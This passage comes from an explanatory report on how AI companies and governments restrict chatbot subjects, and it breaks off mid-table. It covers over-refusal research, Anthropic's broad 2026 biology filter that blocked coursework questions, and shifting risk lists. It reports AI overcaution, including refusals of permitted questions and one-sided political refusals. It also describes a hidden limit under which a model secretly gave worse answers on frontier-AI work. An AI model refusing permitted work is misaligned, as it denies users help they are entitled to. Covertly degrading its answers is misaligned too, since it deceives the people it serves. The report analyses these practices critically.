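The figure of 10 is invented, and a company can only guess at the real number because malicious users don't identify themselves. If 1,000 of the million questions were malicious, about one in 11 blocks by the filter with a 1% error rate would be correct. The 1% is also a guess. The rate for GPT-6 Astra in SecureBio's tests was nearly 5%, although everyday questions are probably easier to classify than test prompts written by biosecurity specialists.

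The same arithmetic explains why a request can score high and still probably be harmless. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of forbidden and allowed examples. In such a set, a score of 0.99 may mean that 99 out of 100 similar requests are forbidden. Among real users, where only one question in 100,000 is malicious, a question with the same score has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious.

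A filter might not need to catch 99% of malicious questions, because someone building a weapon would need many answers. If a project required 20 answers and the filter had a 50% chance of catching each question, all 20 would get through about once in a million attempts. That calculation assumes the filter's errors are independent, but questions from one project resemble each other, so a filter that misses one will tend to miss the next. A company that loosened its filter because weapon builders need many answers would have to test it on whole conversations.

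### The probability at which blocking pays

Whether 10,000 blocked questions are too many depends on what the blocks prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a question is malicious, *B* the value of answering a harmless question, and *H* the damage done by answering a malicious one. The expected value of answering is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Blocking is worth zero, so a company should block when the expected damage exceeds the expected benefit:

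*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If a harmful answer does 9 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good, the company should block any question that is more than 10% likely to be malicious. If it does a million times as much damage, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

For a filter with a 1% error rate, the rule gives three policies. A flagged question has about a 1 in 1,011 chance of being malicious, so if *H* is less than about 1,000 times *B*, the company should switch the filter off and answer every biology question. If *H* is between about 1,000 and 10 million times *B*, it should use the filter as designed. If *H* is larger still, it should block every biology question, because the filter misses one malicious question in a hundred, which leaves about one malicious question in every 10 million it clears.

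Whether the company should use its filter or block all of biology depends on uplift, which is how much one answer raises the chance of a successful attack. *H*, the expected damage from that answer, is the uplift multiplied by the damage from an attack. Suppose an attack would do 100 billion times as much harm as a harmless answer does good (*B*). If one answer raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 in 100,000, *H* is a million times *B*, and the company should use its filter. If the answer raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, *H* is 100 million times *B*, and the company should block all of biology.

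With a fallback to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so *B* becomes the difference in value between the stronger model's answer and the weaker one's, and *H* the difference in damage. For a question about mitochondria, the weaker model's answer is just as good, so *B* is close to zero and even a tiny risk justifies the switch. For a hard problem in drug design, *B* may be large. A company with a fallback can therefore block a lot of elementary biology with little loss to its users, while the specialists who would benefit most from the stronger model lose the most.

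Nothing in the formula refers to biology, and a large enough *H* makes even a very accurate filter seem too permissive. An official who believes that a chatbot's remark about a weak bank could start a financial crisis can enter the cost of the crisis as *H* and conclude that chatbots should not discuss banks. The same method would justify silence about vaccines, elections or any other subject that someone claims could lead to catastrophe.

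Two corrections make the rule harder to abuse. The first is to multiply *H* by the probability that the claimed danger is real, based on evidence such as tests of what a model can do in biology. A bare assertion is almost no evidence. The second is to include unlikely benefits in *B*. One biology question in a million might contribute to a vaccine or reveal a cancer early, so the benefits of answering can be as rare and as large as the harms. A company that leaves out these benefits while counting unlikely catastrophes will block too much.

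### Why training overshoots the line

Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model refuses requests that its own rules allow. The usual test, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts with words or topics that people associate with harm, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench and PHTest use larger, automatically generated sets of prompts. All three measure the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

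Models with similar refusal rates can behave very differently. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from existing test sets and generated five paraphrases of each, which left about 10,000 prompts after automated checks. They then scored how strongly each refusal contradicted the model's treatment of the five most similar prompts it had accepted. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but the contradiction was severe in 40.88% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.40% of Qwen's. A Mistral user could often have got an answer by rewording a refused question, so the refusals did little to protect anyone and mostly annoyed people who took them at face value.

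For this test, Anonto and colleagues kept the prompts that automated safety checkers rated in the middle of their scale. Not all of these were plainly harmless, so a cautious company might defend refusing them. It is harder to defend refusing one prompt but answering a paraphrase with the same intent, since both carry the same risk.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow restriction more directly. They tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics, by training it on tens of thousands of prompts that it should refuse. Its refusal rate on the targeted requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful behavior fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But that version of the model also refused 185 of the 250 safe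 prompts in XSTest (74%), up from five before the training.

XSTest isn't about political persuasion, so the model had learned something much broader than the rule its developers intended. López-Ávila and colleagues explain that a policy switches abruptly from answering to refusing at a line, but a trained model's tendency to refuse changes gradually. Training the model to refuse more on one side of the line also makes it refuse more on the other. Someone who looked only at the 0.14% would have judged this version the safest of all.

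The researchers reduced the problem by adding pairs of prompts to the training, each with one prompt the model should refuse and one on the same topic that it should answer. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. With equal numbers of both kinds, the change is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful answer is less than about seven times the benefit of a harmless one. Most political persuasion probably falls below that threshold. Help with a pandemic weapon would exceed it, although the threshold is higher in practice because real users send far fewer harmful requests than harmless ones.

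These experiments changed a small model's own refusals, and the researchers caution that their training sets were not perfectly matched. Safety training also doesn't have to produce a 74% refusal rate. An earlier method, ThinkSafe, trained the same model on general harmful prompts, and the model then refused only 1.2% of XSTest, with unsafe answers averaging 5.6% on the same three tests. But the comparison suggests that eliminating the last few percentage points of unsafe answers can cause many more needless refusals, and a company that fears a catastrophe will be especially keen to eliminate them.

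### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, with Fable 5, Anthropic began sending most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only what it called a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, said Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to reroute harmless requests less often.

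The breadth of the filter became clear within two days. Journalists at The Verge found that Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain how messenger-RNA vaccines work, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). It also would not explain what causes hay fever, how asthma drugs work or where antibiotic resistance comes from. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" and "What is cancer?". Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions that Fable 5 had declined. Fable 5 answered chemistry questions noticeably more readily, and briefly described the explosive TNT without explaining how to make it.

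An anonymous and undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put numbers on the problem. Its author took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and sent them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the filter blocked 43 of Fable 5's:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
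|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test's author emphasizes that the filter blocked more high-school biology than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four could be due to chance. The overall rate of 36% also depends on the author's choice of subjects. The solid finding is that the filter blocked about 70% of ordinary coursework questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, and none in subjects far from them. At that rate, it would block about 700,000 harmless questions out of the million biology questions in the earlier example, instead of 10,000.

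Anthropic could still report that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because most people use Fable 5 for something other than biology. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how often the filters block a biology teacher.

### The objections and the company's reasons

MRC Free Speech America, which campaigns against censorship by technology companies, collected some of the complaints. A user on X posted a screenshot of Fable 5 pausing at a question about whether mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reported that the system had "kicked" him down to Opus 4.8 after he asked about a study linking weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said on a podcast that powerful companies would divide people into AI haves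 and have-nots, profile them and censor what they received.

Sacks's prediction is a slippery-slope argument that only partly fits the June filter. The classifier examined requests regardless of who sent them, so a professor of medicine and a teenager got the same fallback. The charge of profiling applies better to trusted access, under which Anthropic gave selected organizations a version with fewer safeguards. "Censorship" is also a strong word for an answer from Opus 4.8, which until that week had been the best model most customers could use. Thompson could still ask about breast cancer, though without the improvement he was paying for.

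In the 120-question test, the coding tool returned an error message about a usage policy violation instead of an answer, and the test's author warned that one such error could stop a larger automated job. Fallbacks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 also complicated independent evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit or blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's work.

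Anthropic said it no longer trusted its narrow filter because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. As evidence of the improvement, it described a test with adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Without special training for the task, the new models did better than AI systems built specifically for proteins.

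This result is evidence of a dual-use capability, but only a modest step toward a weapon. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is also a reason to give scientists access, since it shows what the model could contribute to gene therapy. In terms of the blocking rule, the test raises both *H* and *B*.

Neither reason explains the block on mitochondria, which let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic says it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate research from coursework, and that waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. For anyone who wanted Fable 5 for programming or law, the broad filter was clearly better than a delay. It was hardly worse for biologists, who would have had to use Opus 4.8 either way. This is a good argument for a temporary filter, but it gets weaker the longer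 the filter stays in place.

Thompson also had a broader complaint about who makes such judgments. In *AI*, the index of his articles on the subject, he argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. The company does estimate both the danger of its model and the harm done by blocking, and outsiders can't fully check either estimate. In biology, though, the filter mostly works against Anthropic's commercial interest, because it turned away drug companies and laboratories, which are valuable customers.

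### The August rewrite

In early August Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Like the paired prompts in the political experiment, this method teaches a system what counts as harmless. Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving through the safety margin toward the dual-use requests, so the company accepted a smaller margin as well as building a better classifier.

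Anthropic reported that fallbacks related to biology fell by about 85% across its products. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* described this as an 85% cut in blocked questions. The figure measures how often the system switched models, not its error rate. Calculating the share of harmless questions blocked would require knowing how many harmless questions people asked. The figure also doesn't measure how many malicious questions the new classifier missed. If users sent ten, fallbacks could fall by 85% whether it caught nine of them or two. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no number.

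A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result differently. It states that the safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology fallbacks. If 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch had been elementary questions and 100 had been professional research, an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would reduce the total by 76.5%. The two statements agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks were harmless and elementary, or if the filter also became more lenient toward research. Neither account gives the underlying counts.

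The improvement was still large for ordinary users. Anthropic said Fable 5 would now help far more often with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and that doctors and nurses could get more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to trigger fallbacks, by then to the newer Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

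### The position under Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps this division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use the Fable version, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for the Mythos version. Anthropic's help page calls the blocking safeguards "intentionally broad". It tells users that a "large fraction" of dual-use biology questions still fall back from Fable models, and advises against using those models for professional research. According to the page, Anthropic last updated the biology classifier on August 6.

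The remaining restriction lowers scores only slightly on at least one general test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. But an overall score across many sciences can hide a large loss in one of them, as the average over all sessions did in June.

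Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output, and charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It says the charge for blocked requests helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It also says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't publish the rates. The charge weakens the company's financial reason to reduce false positives, because customers pay part of the cost of each one.

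The launch filter meets the definition of scope creep, since a restriction justified by biological weapons spread to questions that have nothing to do with them. Anthropic was unusually open about this. It announced the widening, gave new evidence about its model, promised to narrow the filter, and largely did so within two months. But it still blocks Fable 5.2's answers on much of virology and drug design, considerably more than the narrow set of weapons questions it blocked before June. The restriction applies only to the strongest models. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous.

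The case for the wider boundary depends on how much the newest model would help an attacker. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but wants the company to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. An explanation would also help biologists, who currently can't tell what evidence would persuade Anthropic to narrow the filter again.

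## Which subjects have been added to the restricted list, and which removed?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it put new filters on four subjects: biology, cybersecurity, *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another) and the building of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A year earlier, the company's special safeguards against catastrophic misuse had covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence for the additions ranged from strong to thin, and Anthropic soon cut some of them back. Other companies and governments have also added subjects to their lists and removed others.

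### Anthropic's additions

Anthropic introduced its weapons safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that this model could give serious help to someone building such a weapon, but it could no longer rule that out. The main changes since then are these:

| Date | Change | Main reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It could not rule out serious help |
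| June 9, 2026 | Filters on cybersecurity, and on most biology and chemistry | Test results from a stronger model |
| June 9, 2026 | Filter on distillation | Earlier attempts to copy its models |
| June 9, 2026 | Hidden limit on frontier AI work | Less careful rivals might advance faster |
| June 10–11, 2026 | The hidden limit becomes a visible fallback | Criticism from users |
| Summer 2026 | Opus 5 launches without the broad biology filter, and with a looser cybersecurity filter than Fable 5 | The model is weaker in both areas |
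| August 7, 2026 | Narrower biology filter on Fable 5 | A more precise classifier |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws; distillation becomes harder | Value to defenders; continued copying |

The case for the cybersecurity filter was the strongest, because Anthropic expanded the restriction as the measured danger grew. An older model, Opus 4.6, had no filter that blocked cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety test report released with Fable 5, reports that the unfiltered model scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. It could also carry out several stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic therefore made the filter cover hacking in general, and with the filter on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's attack tasks.

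The system card also describes a biology exercise that is more telling than the test on viral shells. Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the teams had an expert in plant disease, but two of the other three beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. The sample was small, and because every team used the model, the exercise can't show how they would have ranked without it. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its policy's threshold for novel weapons, which is the ability to replace the rare experts such a project would need. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. This means that Anthropic widened its biology filter for a model it judged to be below that threshold.

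Unlike the other three, distillation is a way of using the model rather than a subject. Someone who wants to copy a model may ask it about algebra, contract law or poetry, so the filter has to look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic said it worried that developers in authoritarian countries would copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. It said it had already identified large-scale attempts, but the launch announcement gave no figures. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, found the company's claims about distillation too short on facts to be fully believable. Whether or not the filter improves safety, it protects Anthropic's business. It is unlikely to affect ordinary users much unless their work resembles copying.

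In September, Anthropic closed one publicly documented route to misuse. With Fable 5.1, new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of the model's reasoning. This narrow measure restricts no topics, and it shows that a company can sometimes fight misuse without filtering what people ask about.

### The limit that users could not see

Anthropic's launch announcement described filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The limit on frontier AI work appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, if a user asked for help building a frontier language model, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without notifying the user, rather than refuse or hand the request to Opus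 4.8. Anthropic's examples of affected work were systems that prepare and run a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

The card listed three ways to weaken an answer. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, extra training that changes only a small part of a model, to make a version worse at this kind of work.

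Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures imply a heavy burden on those affected. If the affected organizations were 0.1% of the total and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, they would send about 0.1% of the traffic, and the limit would weaken the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would still be about 3%.

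The company argued that faster AI progress is itself a risk, especially if it helps developers who lack adequate safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

Critics responded within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from people who disagree about much else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI safety is hype used to excuse monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic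 researcher, complained that people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get deliberately worse help.

Taken literally, Neyshabur's complaint overstates the rule, which targeted large-scale model building, not the use of AI in medicine. But a cancer researcher could not check whether the rule had covered a given request. Fable 5, like any model, sometimes writes bad code by mistake. Once users know that it may also do so on purpose, they have reason to distrust every poor answer about machine learning, including the great majority that the limit did not affect. After a visible refusal, they would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

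Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to use openly announced filters on cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones, and asked why it didn't treat AI research the same way. Because Anthropic had hidden only its restrictions on AI research, he suspected that it wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

By June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limit visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's developers explained why the limit was originally hidden. According to the statement, users who can see when a filter triggers can reword a request until it passes, so a visible filter has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden filter doesn't give users that feedback, so the company could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

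The reversal has a drawback. When Anthropic apologized, it warned that users might now see more false positives. Some harmless requests may have triggered the visible limit that would not have triggered the hidden one. But outsiders couldn't measure the hidden limit's errors, so only Anthropic could have known whether it was as narrow as the company said. A visible filter is probably better than a narrower hidden one, because people can complain about it instead of having to take it on trust.

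The system card's list of corrections records the change on June 11. The restriction remained, but flagged requests now go to an Opus model with a notice, as in biology. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors build frontier models, even if its motive is partly commercial.

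A company may well have the right to impose such a limit, but if it cites safety as the reason, it needs evidence. There was little evidence in June. The original text cited the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, but the same system card placed Fable 5's underlying model well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers. It also reported no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. The corrected text no longer gives self-acceleration as a reason and relies instead on the general worry about less careful rivals, which Anthropic had already published in February.

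Better evidence came in November, when Mowshowitz cited an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's models could presumably do something similar for a rival, so the limit is easier to defend on safety grounds now than when the company imposed it. Howard's objection still stands, since the same estimate suggests that Anthropic is itself advancing the frontier faster with the help it denies to others.

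### What Anthropic took off the list

Most of the later changes reduced restrictions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported Fable 5's return on July 1. The export controls that had kept it off the market restricted access to the model, not the subjects it could discuss. With Opus 5, Anthropic declined to extend a restriction rather than lifting one. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback, but the broad biology filter had never applied to the Opus models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model's biology safeguards as similar to those on Opus 4.8.

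That decision still helped people who used Fable 5. The filter on Fable 5 had not changed, but the biology questions it blocked now went to Opus 5, which did better than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic treated finding a flaw differently from exploiting it. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, at finding flaws in software, but was far behind at turning them into attacks. Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocked exploit writing, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its defenses) and the scanning of compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. The company expected Opus 5's filter to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, although it was stricter than Opus 4.8's on a narrow range of tasks.

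Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to search for security flaws because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. A rule based on capability alone would have blocked the search, since Opus 5 was almost as good at it as Anthropic's strongest model. In September Anthropic extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, although that model had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any it had released. The danger had therefore not diminished, but Anthropic had given more weight to the benefit of answering, which critics of broad filters often accuse companies of ignoring.

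The same release tightened the restriction in another way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. More borderline requests on the tasks that were still forbidden might therefore trigger the filter, although the release also made a category of work available. Overall, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

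Anthropic also described the improvement as a 60% drop in false positives, and attributed part of it to the new permission to look for flaws. But that part came from a change in the rule, not from fewer errors. Judging whether restrictions are expanding requires separate figures for rule changes and error reductions.

By the launch of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic had expanded the programs that let organizations apply for the less restricted version. Over seventeen months, the company added several subjects to the list, lifted restrictions on much of biology and part of cybersecurity, and made one hidden restriction visible. The list is longer than it was in May 2025 but shorter than in June 2026.

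### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Leading AI companies have both added persuasion to their safety frameworks and removed it, so it is a good test of whether such lists only grow. These frameworks set out the dangers the companies test for before a release and the safeguards that a bad result would require. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. The April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research and removed persuasion from the framework.

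OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its new framework because persuasion usually works slowly and people can often counter it. To be tracked, a danger had to involve harm that was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The change was not a response to OpenAI's models becoming less persuasive. It had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, as high as it rated that model for any danger. OpenAI left persuasion to its usage policies and its investigations of influence campaigns.

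The change probably had little effect on users. OpenAI responds to the dangers it tracks with tests and safeguards, not by banning the subject, and its models discussed persuasion both before and after. But the conditions make later additions harder. Anyone at the company who wants to track misinformation, for example, now has to explain how it could do sudden or irreparable damage on that scale.

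Google added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The original framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google defined harmful manipulation as the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings, and cited its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The two companies had access to much the same public evidence, so they differed mainly in how they defined a danger serious enough to track.

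Companies do not always add a restriction when a test result is ambiguous, as Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 shows. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safety training could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for the second tier of its harmful-manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test had become too easy to separate strong models from one another, and it measured effects on simulated people. The announcement of Fable 5.1 mentions no new filter on persuasion. In 2025, Anthropic acted on weapons because it could not rule out a danger, and the same reasoning might have led it to add a persuasion filter to Fable 5.1.

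Frameworks can also change without adding or dropping a subject, so comparing only the names of the dangers would miss some changes. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy.

### Changes in usage policies

Usage policies are easier to change than safety frameworks, and companies have often loosened them for reasons unrelated to safety. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. It said that some national-security work fitted its mission, and mentioned a project with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools. The company had found customers and projects it wanted to support, and nothing suggested that military use had become less dangerous.

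In December 2024, Google revised its prohibited-use policy to name some abuses more explicitly, including sexual images made without a person's consent, and to allow exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. Such exceptions can matter more than the list itself, because a policy without them would treat a historian who asks how a propaganda campaign worked the same as a propagandist who wants to run one.

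In August 2025, Anthropic also announced a mix of additions and removals. It spelled out bans on malicious hacking, citing misuse it had detected, and lifted its general ban on political campaign and lobbying material. Its narrower political rule bans deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters. Anthropic said the old rule had got in the way of legitimate political writing and civic education. OpenAI's revised policy of October 2025 still banned political campaigning and lobbying, so a volunteer could now get help with a candidate's leaflet under Anthropic's written rules but not under OpenAI's.

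Anthropic started with a broad political rule and narrowed it in the same year that it introduced the weapons filter. This reversal matters for the slippery-slope argument because critics expected politics to be one of the next subjects restricted, yet a company can evidently become more permissive about politics while becoming stricter about weapons.

### The harms that governments name

Governments' lists differ far more than companies' do. China's was broad from the beginning, the European Union started with a broad definition and then agreed on a shorter working list, and California chose a narrow one:

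| Harm | China's measures (2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | California's act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Not named | Named | Named | Named, if the model acts largely alone |
| Loss of human control | Not named | Named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation or false information | Named | Named | Large-scale manipulation only | Not named |
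| Discrimination | Named | Named | Not on the required list | Not named |
| Subversion, or damage to the country's image | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

China's restrictions have expanded little because they were already broad when the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, damages the country's image, or spreads false and harmful information. Regulators took most of this list from older rules for the Chinese internet. They did not base it on tests of what AI models could do or start with weapons.

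Even here, officials loosened some restrictions. The April 2023 draft also banned content that might disturb the economic or social order, and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text dropped the phrase about economic order and required only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy, a standard that a chatbot can meet.

A technical standard of February 2024 then turned the general list into 31 specific risks. It requires companies to keep one set of test questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't comply by blocking every sensitive topic. This formal cap on over-refusal is part of a system of political censorship, but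 the American companies' published policies have no equivalent.

The EU's AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one that arises from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, through their reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Almost any controversial subject could fit that definition. The accompanying explanation mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also bias, disinformation and threats to economic security.

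The code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, is much more specific. The first draft, in November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final version, in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research and large-scale discrimination are no longer on the required list. But the Act's broad definition remains, and signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, so a dropped subject can return without a change in the law.

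The code may already affect which dangers companies measure. Anthropic lists the code and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* among the rules its compliance framework covers, and that framework is a likely reason why it tests for harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code three months after removing persuasion from its own framework, and so took on a duty to assess that danger again.

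Neither the EU's rules nor California's require chatbots to refuse any subject. California's act requires large developers to publish how they handle *catastrophic risk*, which it limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, so a general account of how H5N1 spreads between mammals, available in any library, would not count.

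## Do models refuse more lawful subjects than they used to?

Researchers measure how often models refuse lawful requests by sending the same prompts to many models, since a list of restricted subjects shows only what a company or government means to restrict. Models from Anthropic and Google refused far fewer prompts about political controversies in 2025 than in early 2024. But some models refuse much more on particular subjects than their average refusal rates suggest, and others write something the user didn't ask for instead of refusing.

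### Two rounds of political prompts

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, read chatbot policies in January 2024 and also tested what the chatbots would write. They dropped one of their six chatbots, Cohere's Coral, because it often argued the opposite of what they requested, and sent 28 prompts to each of the other five. Ten prompts asked for the arguments behind a disputed view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. The five chatbots refused about 41% of the 140 prompts.

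Nearly all the refused requests were for Facebook posts, and whether a chatbot refused often depended on the opinion it was asked to express. Four of the five chatbots would write a post in favor of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments but would not write a post against it. The same number would argue against banning abortion but not for a ban.

For *“That Violates My Policies”*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger test in August and September 2025, with 64 prompts for each of eight models, or 512 in total. They added subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election, and left out anything illegal or related to existential risks. The models answered these shares of the prompts:

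| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All prompts | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
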